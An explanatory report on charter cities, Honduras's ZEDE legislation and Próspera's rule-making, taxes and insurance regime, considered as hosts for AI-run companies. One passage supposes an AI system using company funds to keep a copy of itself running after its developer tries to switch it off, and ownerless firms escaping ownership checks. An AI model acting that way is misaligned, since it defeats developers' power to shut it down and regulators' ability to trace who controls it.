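# Próspera and other charter cities as hosts for AI-run firms

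## What is a charter city, and what would an AI-run firm want from one?

A charter city is a new settlement whose rules and institutions differ from those of the surrounding country. The economist Paul Romer proposed the idea in 2009 as a way for poor countries to escape bad laws. Próspera, a privately governed zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, grew out of that idea. It writes most of its own commercial law and registers companies for people who live abroad. Since 2026 its registry has also let AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) form companies. Próspera could therefore host an AI-run firm, meaning a company in which an AI system makes the business decisions, whether or not a human owns it.

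### Special economic zones, charter cities and private zones

The charter city grew out of the special economic zone, which is much more common. *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 investment report by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, defines a zone as a clearly marked area with some infrastructure support and business rules that differ from those in the rest of the economy. These rules mostly concern customs and tax, but they can also cover foreign ownership, land or employment. UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies, more than 1,000 of them less than five years old. Many had drawn few investors or had little contact with local suppliers. A private firm may build and manage a zone, but the country's courts, company law and contract law usually apply inside it much as they do outside.

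A charter city changes those as well. In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, Romer (2010) observed that poor countries copy technologies fairly easily but good rules hardly at all. A government that wants to change the rules for a whole nation has to persuade or coerce everyone. Romer proposed instead to take an essentially uninhabited piece of land, big enough for some 10 million people, write new rules for it, and let anyone who likes the rules move in. The examples were Hong Kong, which Britain administered, and Shenzhen, where China adopted market rules and a thinly populated area became a city of about 15 million.

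Romer offered two possibilities for who would run a charter city. One was a city manager with wide powers who answers to elected leaders, much as a central banker does. The other was a partnership with a foreign government whose promises investors would trust more than those of the host state, the country where the zone lies. In *Charter Cities Basics*, Brandon Fuller, a colleague of Romer's at New York University, describes three roles: a host country supplies the land, a source country supplies the people, and a guarantor country guarantees the charter. A single country can fill all three roles, as China did with Shenzhen.

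Later accounts tend to describe only the foreign-run version. OxPol, Oxford's politics blog, describes charter cities as quasi-sovereign units under foreign guarantors, and Próspera's founders have called that arrangement uncomfortably close to neocolonialism. Both criticisms are fair to only part of the proposal. The Charter Cities Institute, which advocates for charter cities, describes them more loosely in *Introduction to Charter Cities* (2022) as "new cities with new rules", without specifying who governs.

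In a privately governed zone, a company does much of what Romer assigned to governments. It buys the land, drafts the charter, recruits the residents and relies partly on the zone's revenue. *Creating the First Honduran ZEDE* (2021), a paper by Próspera's founder Erick Brimen and others at the company, argues that Romer paid too much attention to the city. It attributes growth to the "special jurisdiction", a bounded area with autonomy from the national legislature over most public policy, and treats a city as only one of the things people can build there. The jurisdiction matters more than the city to a software business, which can use the legal system without using the city's physical infrastructure.

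The private version also has no guarantor country. Próspera relies instead on a two-thirds voting rule in the Honduran Congress and on treaties that let foreign investors claim damages from the state. Residents consent by signing a contract, the Agreement of Coexistence. Accountability is weaker than in Romer's scheme because the company holds a veto on the zone's governing council, according to Startupbusiness' *Pròspera, a unique jurisdiction in the world*, an otherwise promotional article. Próspera rejects the label "private, for-profit city" and describes the zone as a local government of Honduras in partnership with a private organizer. That description is accurate about the zone's legal form but leaves open who has final authority.

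Romer left the Honduran project in 2012, citing the government's lack of transparency. Honduras had amended its constitution in 2011 to allow an earlier type of zone, and its president named Romer to a Transparency Commission to vet each zone. Romer then learned from newspapers that a government agency had signed an agreement with a private company, and officials would not show it to him. The government had never published the decree that created the commission, and now held that the commission did not legally exist. In a statement published as Marginal Revolution's *Paul Romer on what happened in Honduras* (2012), Romer suggested that Congress might want a separate right to approve any agreement that could burden the state, for example by letting a private party claim damages from it.

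The Supreme Court struck down those zones in 2012. Congress tried again in 2013 with the Zone for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDE), and Próspera was set up as one. Próspera's developers had brought a damages claim of roughly $11 billion by the time Bloomberg Law published *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* (2025). Romer told the reporters that Próspera was "like a gated community" and nowhere near a model for helping a country develop.

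Próspera lies beside the fishing village of Crawfish Rock, on an island that lives largely from tourism. Brimen, a Venezuelan-born fund manager, founded it with the Guatemalan Gabriel Delgado Ayau through a Delaware company, Honduras Próspera Inc., and won Honduran approval in December 2017. Its backers include the Pronomos Capital fund, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the investment arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Jackman (2025), in *Inside the libertarian charter city of Próspera*, reports that it had raised just over $150 million and that in April 2025 it had 600 acres, 280 registered businesses and just over 200 full-time residents, compared with the 100,000 residents described in early pitches. Próspera's *e-Gov Portal* gives undated figures of more than 1,700 residents and 1,000 acres. The resident count probably includes e-residents, who live abroad but have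 a legal status that lets them use the registry, since the political science site Good Authority counts around 2,000 residents and e-residents together. The acreage agrees with *ZEDE Próspera*, in which the Honduran journalist Perdomo found that the zone had taken in over four million square metres, or roughly 1,000 acres. The Supreme Court declared the ZEDE regime unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera is still open. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) attacks the government for signing a cooperation agreement with it in July 2026.

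Other founders want to build similar cities. El Imparcial's *Un inversionista tecnológico de 47 años quiere convertir el 12% de una isla* (2026) describes Destiny, a proposed tax-free private city on the Caribbean island of Nevis with its own courts, security force and rules.

### Why software needs a company

Legal personality is the standing to own property, make contracts, sue, and be sued. Adult humans and companies have it, but software generally doesn't. Legally, a program is a thing that somebody owns or licenses, and what it does counts as the act of whoever uses it, or as nobody's act.

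Suppose an AI agent runs a translation business online and keeps its earnings in bitcoin. It can spend the coins, because anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend them and no court has to agree. But when it rents a server, the contract binds the person whose name is on the account. If a customer doesn't pay, the agent can't sue. If a thief copies the key and empties the wallet, the agent loses money it controlled but never legally owned. And if the agent cheats a supplier, the supplier has to find a human to sue.

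An AI that isn't a legal person could act through a company, which is one. A company comes into existence when a registry enters it, holds assets in its own name, and can outlast its founders. Its owners normally lose no more than they put in. But somebody has to make decisions and sign for the company, and company law determines who may do so. If the law lets a manager hand those decisions to software, or lets software be the manager, the AI can decide how the company uses its money.

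How much of the human role is left varies a good deal, and three grades of AI-run firm need separate treatment:

- In a *human-owned firm*, a human owns the company and an AI manages it. The owner can replace the AI, overrule it or close the business, and takes the loss if things go badly. This is the least exotic grade, since owners already delegate decisions to employees and to software.
- In a *firm with paper humans*, people appear in the documents as owners or managers but do not decide anything. One of them might be a paid nominee who signs whatever the AI drafts, or a founder who stopped reading the reports a year ago.
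- In an *ownerless firm*, no human owner exists. The nearest legal form is the memberless company, which continues to exist with no owner, governed only by its operating agreement (the private contract that lays down how the company runs). Unless that agreement gives someone the power to dismiss the AI, no one inside the company has it.

A registrar can't tell from the file whether humans actually control a firm or are only named as its owners, because the documents are the same in both cases. The difference is in what those humans do, which can change without anyone submitting a form. A firm with no owner at least looks unusual on paper, provided the registry asks who the owner is.

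All three need much the same things in order to trade. A zone can supply some of them by itself.

| Need | What goes wrong without it | Can a zone supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The firm has no legal personality | Yes, while its registry has legal force |
| Enforceable contracts | Customers and suppliers can walk away | Only between parties who accept the zone's law |
| Property | Assets belong to whoever holds the account or the key | Inside the zone; elsewhere local law decides |
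| A bank or payment account | Most customers have no way to pay | Partly, through cryptocurrency or a local bank |
| A court | The firm has no remedy when someone cheats it | It can give a ruling, but not seize assets abroad |
| Recognition by others | Foreign courts, banks and suppliers can ignore the firm | No |

A human-owned firm has an easier time with the lower half of the table because its owner can show a bank a passport, which an ownerless firm can't do. Próspera treats bitcoin as legal tender, and Startupbusiness notes that a company there can operate without banks by working entirely on blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. That might be enough for a firm that sells digital services to other cryptocurrency users, but in most countries it wouldn't allow the firm to get a mortgage or run a payroll.

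### Why a country might object, and how a zone could get round it

A country could have several reasons to limit what AI systems may own, or control through companies. One is that AI systems may be harder to deter than people, who obey the law partly because they fear prison, ruin and disgrace. An AI can't go to prison, and a fine on a firm with no owners takes no person's money. If the firm's account is empty, the AI can abandon the firm and register another. One agency advertises that it can form a Próspera company in 24 hours.

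Money also lets an AI system rent computing power, hire people and pay for its own continued operation. A developer who wants to switch the system off may find a company abroad paying to keep a copy running. A company has no fixed lifespan and never has to divide its wealth among heirs, so a successful ownerless firm could reinvest everything indefinitely.

The more familiar worry is crime. Authorities trace dirty money by asking for a company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. An ownerless firm has no one to name, and a firm whose humans are in charge only on paper would name someone who doesn't really control it. ZEDEs had raised suspicions about money laundering even before AI-run firms were a consideration. Ricardo Zúniga, a former US special envoy to the region, told Bloomberg that their structure was a red flag where money laundering was already a huge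 concern. Brimen denies any illegal activity at Próspera.

A permissive zone could undercut such limits through jurisdictional arbitrage, which means registering where the rules are most convenient and doing business elsewhere. Suppose one country refuses to register any company without a human owner, so the people behind an AI system form the company in a zone that allows it. Many courts decide whether a foreign company exists, and who may act for it, by the law of the place that registered it. The company can therefore sign contracts in the strict country, and perhaps hold assets there, as a foreign firm. A single permissive registry is enough to limit the ban's effect to companies that don't register abroad.

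Zones have a motive to host AI-run firms. UNCTAD describes governments offering increasingly generous incentives as they compete for investment that can move easily, and a firm without a factory or staff can move especially easily. A private zone operator that earns money from each registration has an even more direct motive.

How well the manoeuvre works depends mostly on the bottom row of the table. The strict country can refuse to recognise ownerless foreign companies, or forbid its banks to serve any company that can't name a human owner, and a zone with a few hundred residents has no way to retaliate. These measures would immediately hurt a firm that wants land, loans or licences in that country, but might barely affect one that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on computing power, as long as its suppliers don't ask who owns it.

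A permissive approach has some merit. A registered company has a name, an address for legal papers and perhaps assets that a court can reach, which gives a victim more to pursue than an anonymous program with a wallet does. Próspera also requires its businesses to carry liability insurance, and Brimen argued to Jackman that an insurer with its own money at stake will supervise a firm more closely than any bureaucrat. That seems plausible for ordinary accidents, where insurers have long records to price from, but they have hardly any for AI-run companies. Insurance also pays compensation only after the harm is done, and it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the AI system.

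Romer justified new rules on the grounds that the people living under them would have chosen to do so. This holds reasonably well for someone who moves to Roatán and signs the Agreement of Coexistence, but not for a customer in another country who has never heard of the zone but deals with an AI-run firm based there.

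## What powers did Honduras's ZEDE law hand to private zones?

Próspera can register companies only because a Honduran statute allowed zones like it to make their own laws. Congress passed the statute in 2013, a year after the Supreme Court struck down a similar scheme, and parts of it are easier to understand as a response to that ruling.

### The 2011 regions and the 2012 ruling

In January 2011 Congress amended the constitution to allow special development regions, known by their Spanish initials as REDs. Each would have had its own judges, laws, government and police. According to the Associated Press' *Honduran supreme court rejects ‘model cities’ idea*, a region could also have signed international trade and investment agreements and set its own immigration policy. A US-based group was expected to put up $15 million for the first one, near Puerto Castilla on the Caribbean coast. The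 Garifuna, a people of mixed indigenous and African descent who live along that coast, objected to the use of their land.

Oscar Cruz, a former constitutional prosecutor, challenged the scheme as "a state within the state". In October 2012 the Constitutional Chamber, a panel of five Supreme Court judges, ruled against the regions by four votes to one. The judges reasoned that the foreign investment Honduras expected "implies transferring national territory" (Common Dreams, 2012), which the constitution forbids. Because the panel was split, the case had to go to the full court of 15 (Fox News, *Honduran constitutional court rules privately run cities would be unconstitutional*), which agreed by 13 to 2 two weeks later.

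The court had struck down a constitutional amendment, Decree 283-2010, as Upside Down World's *Honduras* recorded. It could do so because Honduran law treats some articles of the constitution, called *pétreos* ("set in stone"), as beyond amendment. This doctrine protects the national territory and the form of government, and Congress restated it in a decree published in the official gazette (La Gaceta, 2022). Even a large majority in Congress can't legalize a zone that violates one of these articles.

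On 12 December 2012, Congress removed the four of the chamber's five judges who had ruled against the regions. The removal passed with 97 of 128 votes, according to Radio América's *Conadeh registra al menos 19 sentencias dictadas por la CorteIDH*. The fifth judge, Oscar Chinchilla, had cast the only vote for the regions. CounterVortex's *Honduras* described him as a close friend of Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Congress and a promoter of the project.

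The immediate trigger for the removal was a decision against a law for purging the police, though the removal looks like revenge for the ruling on the regions. President Porfirio Lobo had criticised three of the justices' rulings that year, according to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Honduras Is Internationally Responsible for the Arbitrary Removal of Four Justices* (2024). After the last of these, Congress appointed an investigating committee, and two days later it voted to remove the justices while soldiers and police surrounded the building. Nobody had notified the justices, who followed the events on television. The Inter-American Court found that Congress had misused its powers to punish them for their decisions, and in the court's full judgment Honduras concedes that the removal was "arbitrary and illegal".

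### The second attempt

Hernández brought a new package to Congress in January 2013 and said it took account of the court's objections. Honduras Culture and Politics' *Not Really Model Cities Again* (2013), a blog post, questioned why he had bothered, since he had just got rid of the judges who raised them. Congress approved the constitutional amendments on 23 January and ratified them on 30 January. Amendments must pass in two successive yearly sessions, but the votes could be a week apart because one session was ending as the next began. The organic law, the statute that fills in the constitutional outline, followed in June and took effect on 6 September.

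The main concession is in Article 329 of the constitution, as printed in La Gaceta's *Decreto No. 236-2012* (2013). It keeps the new zones, the ZEDEs, under national legislation on sovereignty, the application of justice, defence, foreign relations, elections, identity documents and passports. A ZEDE therefore could not sign treaties, although a RED could have. The organic law begins by declaring every ZEDE an inalienable part of Honduras (Bell, 2013, *Official ZEDE Statute, Unofficial English Translation, and Commentary*).

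The 2013 law kept much of the rest of the 2011 scheme. The 2011 amendment, quoted in International IDEA's *Issues of sub-national referendums regulated at the national level*, described the regions as a means of adopting technologies with high added value in a stable and transparent environment, and the 2013 law repeats this almost word for word. The zones kept their own courts, police and taxes. The redraft mostly offered assurances in response to the judges' central objection, the loss of territory.

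The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the new framework in May 2014. Honduras Próspera's *Request for Arbitration* (2022), which opened the company's treaty claim, relies on that ruling and on the large majorities in Congress (110 to 13 for the amendments, 102 to 26 for the organic law) to show that the framework was settled. The ruling is weaker evidence than it looks, because people had assumed since the removals that the court was beholden to the National Party's leadership and to Hernández, as Marsteintredet observed in a commentary on the court's later decision about presidential re-election.

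### Creating a zone without a local vote

Under Article 329, only Congress can create a zone, by a qualified majority and after a local plebiscite. No plebiscite is required where population density is low, meaning fewer permanent inhabitants per square kilometre than the rural average.

In Article 39 of the organic law, Congress went further and declared in advance that the low-density areas of every department bordering the Caribbean or the Gulf of Fonseca were subject to the regime. A landowner in those areas could join by making a declaration before a notary and entering the property in the zone's register. Article 39 can be read as Congress using its exclusive power once for both coastlines, or as Congress giving that power away.

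Honduras Próspera took this route. Its application and the certificate that incorporated its land as a zone are both dated 29 December 2017. The neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock had no right to a vote, because the law provides for a plebiscite only inside a proposed zone and only where population density is high. Honduras Próspera cites a community resolution as evidence that the village welcomed it, but the resolution is from June 2019, a year and a half after the zone was created.

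Article 28 of the organic law let the state, acting through a ZEDE, expropriate property that the zone needed for its development or expansion. The owner was due the replacement value but could contest the taking only by arbitration, and nothing could halt it in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance in the Marron Institute's *Honduras Update* (2011), given for the earlier regions, that reform "needn't involve coercion". Article 43 protected land that the government had titled to indigenous and Afro-descendant peoples, but this did little for communities without such a title.

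### The committee and the Technical Secretary

The Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices, which had 21 seats, supervised all the zones. The President appointed its members and Congress ratified them, though another clause let the committee fill its own vacancies. Members needed an international reputation in business, academia, non-profit work or public service, but didn't have to be Honduran. They included the American anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist and the Austrian free-market economist Barbara Kolm.

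The committee approved or rejected each zone's rules, chose its taxes from options set out in the law, drew up the list of candidates for its courts and hired its auditors. It could also reserve adjoining land for a zone's expansion. On paper, Honduras kept ultimate control because the committee was a national authority, as Honduras Próspera argues. But the law set no term of office for members and no procedure for dismissing them, so a later government had no obvious way to replace a committee it disliked. The committee also promoted the programme it regulated. In the spring of 2016 it invited Brimen, Próspera's founder, to the capital and pitched the ZEDE programme to him, and it approved his zone the following year.

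Each zone's chief executive and legal representative was its Technical Secretary, who had to be Honduran by birth and served a renewable seven-year term. The secretary drafted the zone's rules, sent them to the committee for approval, and signed contracts in the zone's name. The committee appointed the secretary, but residents made the nomination in densely populated zones, while the "promoters or organizers", meaning the developer, made it in sparsely populated ones.

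That right of nomination is the most direct governing power the organic law gives a private company. The law gives nearly all other powers to the ZEDE itself, a public body with its own legal personality and the functions of a municipality. A developer that wanted more power, such as the veto Próspera's company holds on the zone's council, had to get it through the zone's charter, which the Technical Secretary issued and the committee approved.

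### Courts, arbitration and criminal law

The organic law let a ZEDE's courts use common law, in which earlier decisions bind later ones, instead of Honduras's civil law, in which judges mainly apply written codes. The courts could borrow foreign precedents until they had enough of their own. The national Judicial Council appointed the judges, who could be foreigners, but it had to choose from the committee's list. Under the constitution, Congress had to approve any foreign legal system, and that system had to protect human rights at least as well as Honduran law did.

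Few business disputes would have reached these judges. Article 20 sent all contract and property cases to binding arbitration unless both sides signed an agreement to go to court. The loser couldn't appeal on the merits and could only ask for the award to be annulled. People who lived or operated in a zone could also agree on a court or arbitrator elsewhere. Arbitration mattered even more because the Supreme Court didn't formally establish the zones' special jurisdiction until June 2021, nearly eight years after the law took effect.

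Under Article 41, the only national laws that applied inside a zone were the decrees on the anthem, flag and other national symbols, the legislation on territorial waters, and the criminal law, with drug trafficking and money laundering among the crimes named. The criminal law applied only until the zone had its own or, "subject to Congressional approval" in Bell's translation, incorporated laws from elsewhere. The Spanish is unclear on whether a criminal code written by the zone needed that approval too. Each zone was also to have its own police, prosecutors, intelligence service and prisons.

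This short list is hard to reconcile with the constitution, which keeps the zones under national legislation on "the application of justice". Article 8 of the organic law ranks the constitution above all other law in a zone, so a judge who read that phrase broadly could have applied a good deal more national law there.

### Taxes and the state's share

A ZEDE collected and spent its own taxes. Article 29 capped income tax at 12% for individuals and 16% for companies, and value added tax at 5%. The zone could set its own rates for property taxes or a single flat tax. It could borrow, but without a state guarantee, and every loan contract had to include a statement that Honduras wasn't liable.

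In return, the zone owed 12% of its tax revenue to the rest of the country. The money went into trusts, split equally among the judiciary, local projects chosen by Congress, projects chosen by the executive, the country's municipalities and the armed forces. A low-tax zone therefore owed little. If a company made a profit of $1 million and paid the maximum 16%, the zone would collect $160,000 and pass on $19,200. At a 2% rate, it would pass on $2,400.

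### The clauses meant to make repeal hard

Any investor would have remembered what happened to the regions, and the 2013 texts contain several layers of protection against a change of mind:

- *Majority.* Under Article 329 Congress can amend, interpret or repeal the organic law only with two-thirds of its members, which is 86 of 128.
- *Referendum.* Once a zone's population passes 100,000, its inhabitants must also vote. Próspera, with a few hundred residents, has never come near that figure.
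- *Transition.* Under Article 45 of the organic law, the rights of residents and investors continue for at least ten years after a repeal.
- *Legal stability guarantees.* The same article keeps the law in force for as long as any stability contract with a resident or investor specifies, which can be much longer than ten years.

The Technical Secretary signs those stability contracts, so in a sparsely populated zone, a person nominated by the developer could bind Honduras to the developer for decades. This happened with Próspera's agreement in 2021. The organic law doesn't give Congress the separate right of approval that Romer suggested in 2012.

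Honduras Próspera also relies on Honduras's treaty with Kuwait, which protects the ZEDE framework for "not less than fifty (50) years". The treaty most obviously benefits Kuwaiti investors, but Article 32 of the organic law contains a most-favoured-nation clause, which automatically gives everyone operating in a zone any better treatment that Honduras grants under an international trade agreement. The company reads this clause as extending the 50-year guarantee to every ZEDE investor. That reading is open to dispute, because the clause comes at the end of an article about customs and refers to trade agreements, whereas the Kuwait treaty covers investment protection.

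These protections were all designed to restrain Congress and are much less useful against a court. The Constitute Project's *Honduras 1982 (rev. 2013)* provides that a ruling that a law is unconstitutional takes effect immediately and abolishes the law, without a two-thirds vote. The promise that investors' rights will outlive a repeal is itself part of the organic law, so it is doubtful that the promise would survive a ruling that the law was invalid. The zones later faced a repeal in 2022 and an adverse court ruling in 2024.

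### The zones that formed

Officials had hoped for many zones. In October 2017 the government named seven priority areas and projected more than 600,000 jobs within four years. The organic law listed a dozen types of zone, including financial centres, autonomous cities, and mining and forestry zones.

Only a handful of ZEDEs were created. Próspera was the first, with land on Roatán and a planned second hub at the mainland port of La Ceiba, and it aimed at professionals, medical firms and light manufacturing. In a filing, the company Honduras Próspera names two later ZEDEs in other parts of the country, Mariposa and Morazán. Morazán, near the factory city of Choloma, was designed as a town of rented homes for industrial workers. Lists of ZEDEs usually also include Orquídea, an agricultural zone in the south, but the filing does not. Of these zones, Próspera has the most to offer a company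 with no premises in Honduras, because it set out to attract foreign businesses that could register remotely.

### What this meant for companies

The organic law has no chapter on companies. Zones can write their own company law because Article 41, which lists the national laws that apply in them, doesn't include Honduras's commercial code. A zone can therefore decide what kinds of company exist, who may own or manage them, and what they must disclose. Honduras kept all or part of several related powers.

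| Matter | What the zone could do | What Honduras kept |
|---|---|---|
| Company law | Write its own | Whatever the constitution itself requires |
| Money | Allow any freely convertible means of payment and free movement of capital | Rules on capital entering the rest of the country |
| Trade | Import free of duty | Duties on goods and services sold to the rest of Honduras |
| Staff | Write labour rules within international standards | A 90% quota of Honduran workers, which only Congress could relax |
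| Crime | Run its own police and prosecutors | The criminal law, by default |
| Foreign relations | Nothing | Treaties, passports and identity documents |

Article 334 of the constitution may limit the power in the first row, because it places commercial companies under the supervision of a national Superintendent of Companies. The constitution applies in a ZEDE "as applicable", and neither the constitution nor the ZEDE law specifies whether Article 334 applies. If it does, a zone could design its own forms of company, but the national superintendent would still supervise them.

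The organic law opened the zones to "any natural or legal person" of any nationality. Software is neither, so an AI system couldn't itself join a zone under the statute, though a company it managed could. The labour quota would have little effect on such a company if it had no staff. The criminal law would matter more, since money laundering remained a crime inside the zone whatever its company rules allowed.

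Article 3 gave contracts and official acts made in a ZEDE full force in the rest of Honduras, and abroad "in accordance to the rules of reciprocity". Honduran courts had to follow the article while the law stood, but it couldn't bind foreign courts. A zone that wanted a treaty to secure recognition abroad would have had to ask the Honduran government to negotiate one.

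## How does Próspera make and enforce its own rules?

The organic law left Próspera free to write most of its own civil and commercial law. Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws* (2019) sets out how it does so. The charter ranks above the zone's other enactments, which are statutes, regulations that fill in their details, temporary ordinances and administrative resolutions. The Technical Secretary issues all of these, but only after a nine-member council approves them.

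### The council and the company's veto

Próspera's council has nine members, called trustees. Honduras Próspera Inc., the company that founded the zone, chooses four, and the Technical Secretary holds one seat. Residents are supposed to choose the other four, but landowners choose two of those until the zone has more than 6,000 residents per square kilometre, or about 24,000 people on 1,000 acres. Until August 2025, each landowner had one vote per square metre of land. The zone's own rules now determine how landowners vote.

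Any kind of rule needs six votes, two-thirds of all nine council seats. The company's four trustees can therefore block any rule, but they need two more votes to pass one. The company would keep this veto even if residents filled every seat the charter promises them. Residents would then have five votes, from four trustees and a Technical Secretary of their choosing, which is one too few to make or repeal a rule in council. Amending the charter also takes six votes.

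Próspera ZEDE's website lists only seven trustees on its nine-seat council: the Technical Secretary, four from the company, two from property owners and none from residents. Empty seats still count towards the total, so six of the seven trustees have to agree. Brimen, the company's founder, is one of its four trustees and also the council's secretary. Outside an emergency, the council needs the secretary or a stand-in for a quorum, so Brimen can stop a meeting by staying away if no stand-in attends.

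Trustees must disclose conflicts of interest and abstain from votes those conflicts affect. The charter makes an exception for the company's trustees, who may own shares in the company and vote on matters that affect it if the shareholding is disclosed or publicly known.

Residents gain power as the zone grows. They can nominate the Technical Secretary if the zone is dense enough when the current secretary's term ends. The charter takes this density test from the organic law and originally set the threshold at 35 people per square kilometre, whereas Erick Brimen's *Honduras Próspera* gives a threshold of 1,000 residents. Jackman's figures for April 2025 imply a density of more than 80 people per square kilometre, so residents may already qualify to nominate the next secretary, although every candidate must first sign an agreement with the company to abide by the charter. Once the population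 passes 10,000, residents can also repeal rules by referendum.

The national oversight committee can reject a statute within 60 days or a regulation within 15. If it doesn't respond in that time, the rule is approved automatically. Próspera ZEDE's list of statutes shows that the zone often relied on automatic approval. For example, the land title law went to the committee on 1 April 2019 and was approved automatically on 31 May. The committee expressly approved a few statutes, including the tax statute.

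### A legal code that binds by contract

The Roatán Common Law Code, adopted in December 2018, supplies the zone's basic civil law. Brimen traces it to the restatements of the American Law Institute, in which legal scholars summarise the rules that US judges have developed, and to the model commercial codes of the Uniform Law Commission. Under the code, a person who injures someone is generally liable if a reasonable person would have taken more care. Following local custom counts as evidence of care but isn't conclusive.

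Frazee, who writes Próspera's help pages, defends the choice of common law by arguing that common-law countries do better economically. A comparison between whole countries is weak evidence for a zone that has borrowed the text of the law but has hardly any judgments of its own. The borrowed text is still useful because US lawyers and investors will recognise much of the code.

Everyone who joins the zone, including companies and e-residents, signs an Agreement of Coexistence with it. Signatories accept the charter and the zone's authority over them, and receive a bill of rights in return. The agreement binds later administrations and can include a legal stability guarantee. E-residents cannot vote, so someone who registers a company from abroad has no say in changing the zone's laws.

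The agreement also gives the code a second legal basis. After the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling, Colindres, the current Technical Secretary, advised businesses in *A Letter from Próspera ZEDE's Technical Secretary Jorge Colindres* that the code would still bind residents and e-residents by contract, even on the worst reading of the ruling. But a contract can't bind people who never signed it, and Colindres warned that a Próspera company might not have limited liability against their claims.

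### The contractor that runs public services

A private firm, the General Service Provider, does much of the zone's administration. The charter requires the zone to hand over as many services as is feasible, except police, courts, custody of public money and the independent review of the provider's own work. The contract can last 50 years, and the provider collects fees and a share of the zone's tax revenue. Ending the contract takes six council votes, so the company's trustees can block its dismissal.

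The provider, North Bay GSP, Inc., also regulates. It issued building standards in July 2025 in Próspera ZEDE's *GSP Provisional Determination on the RCLC Standards of Reasonable Care* (2025), and Colindres signed them as the company's acting manager. Colindres, who leads the zone's government, was thus also running the contractor that the government is supposed to review.

### Taxes

The charter caps each tax, and the zone has set its rates at or below the caps. Próspera advertises four.

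| Tax | Stated rate | What it comes to | Charter's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business income | 10% | 1% of gross revenue | 10% |
| Personal income | 10% | 5% of gross income | 10% |
| Value added | 5% | 2.5% of the retail price | 5% |
| Land value | 1% | 1% of market value | 2.5% |

The business figure is low because Próspera treats a tenth of a company's revenue as profit. A company with revenue of $1 million pays $10,000 whatever its actual profit. If that profit is $800,000, as it could be for a software firm with few costs, the tax is 1.25% of it. A shop that makes a $20,000 profit on the same revenue would pay half of it in tax. The zone taxes only income that arises in Próspera, and Honduras taxes what a company earns in the rest of the country.

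Próspera ZEDE's website says the zone caps total taxes at 7.5% of its economic output. Under the charter, that cap takes effect only in 2030 or when the zone has more than 50,000 physical residents, whichever comes later.

### Choosing a rulebook

Regulatory election, the rule that lets a business choose its own regulations, applies to ten industries. Frazee's *Regulated Industries* lists them as agriculture, construction, food, finance and insurance, health, energy, manufacturing, mining, waste management and private security. Any other business, such as an online translation service, operates under the common law code and doesn't have to choose. Someone who only carries out a regulated firm's instructions doesn't have to choose either.

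A business that isn't sure whether its work is regulated can ask the council and the Technical Secretary. While the request is pending, Próspera exempts it from the harsher liability that some regulated firms face, provided it asked in good faith and hasn't yet hurt anyone.

A regulated business can then do one of three things.

A business in Próspera can adopt another country's rules for its industry. It must then follow all of them, including those of a particular city, as if it were operating there. Frazee's *Best Practice Peer Countries* lists 30 jurisdictions as of August 2023, among them the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Estonia and Dubai. Próspera elsewhere gives the number of foreign countries as 35. A business can also choose Honduras's own rules.

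An inspector in Houston has no authority to license a clinic on Roatán, so the zone asks only for compliance in good faith. Frazee, in *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries*, suggests hiring a retired inspector to swear that the business would have received its permit in Houston. A firm that already holds a licence in the chosen country can show compliance much more easily. Without one, a firm adopts the foreign rules but is not supervised by the foreign regulator, and how strict a rule is depends largely on the official who enforces it.

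A business can **propose its own rules** by petitioning the council and the Technical Secretary. It must show that its draft protects people's legal rights at least as well as the alternatives. Próspera recommends assembling the draft from existing Honduran or foreign regulations. If the council approves, the draft becomes a regulation that similar firms can also adopt. The regulation then faces only the committee's 15-day review, although it may govern an entire industry. A business that files a complete draft in good faith can operate under it before the council decides.

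According to Próspera, these rulebooks include Próspera Financial Regulation A for finance and two that health firms can choose between. Próspera's *Privacy Policy* (2025) states that the trust that holds the zone's own revenue and its trustee, a company called Motus, have chosen "Próspera Fintech Regulation A".

If a business chooses no set of rules, the common law code alone governs it, but on harsher terms. A business that wrongfully injures someone can owe three times the damage plus the victim's legal fees, according to Frazee in *Regulatory Environment*. Its owners, directors and officers can also be personally liable, up to their last year's salary or their investment in the company, whichever is greater.

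The victim still has to show that the business did something wrong, so this is not strict liability, which is a duty to pay even when nobody was at fault. A firm that adopts a detailed rulebook avoids triple damages and can cite its compliance as good evidence of care. It must disclose its choice in all related contracts, because hiding it also exposes the firm to triple damages.

### Insurance instead of permission

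A regulated business can choose a foreign rulebook without government approval, but it generally can't open without insurance. The insurer can refuse if the risk is unreasonably high, the staff seem unqualified, no suitable expert is available or the business would probably break Honduran criminal law. In practice, the insurer does much of what a licensing agency does elsewhere.

All full-time residents need basic liability cover, and a regulated business adds an extra section to its policy. At first this section is an interim version, which gives the insurer broad discretion to inspect the business and demand changes. Within three to six months, an auditor should recommend a final version with fixed standards. The business then hires its own expert to certify, usually every quarter, that it meets those standards. An expert who certifies fraudulently owes three times the resulting loss. The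 insurer's auditor also makes random checks, usually twice a year, at the business's expense. If the insurer cancels the policy, the business can no longer legally operate in the zone.

The policy pays even when the insured deliberately caused the harm, though the insurer can then demand the money back. That protects victims better than ordinary liability insurance, which commonly excludes deliberate wrongdoing. But the policy covers only losses from cases before the zone's default arbitration provider, and only when no other insurance will pay.

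Frazee expects private insurers to compete for this business. Until they do, firms can turn to the insurer of last resort, the Próspera Insurance Company, which publishes its terms partly to encourage other insurers to enter the market. A rejected applicant can bring a claim under the bill of rights, but whoever loses pays both sides' legal costs.

Prior permission has also returned in at least one industry. Under the July 2025 building standards, builders in two of the zone's districts who follow Roatán's rules or the common law alone can't start work until the provider or the insurer authorises it in writing. The provider may waive any requirement "at its sole discretion". An exception for buildings is reasonable, since money can't undo the harm from a collapse. But the provider made this change by administrative action, without a council vote on the standards themselves, so a business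 that relies on the common law default can't assume it will stay lightly regulated.

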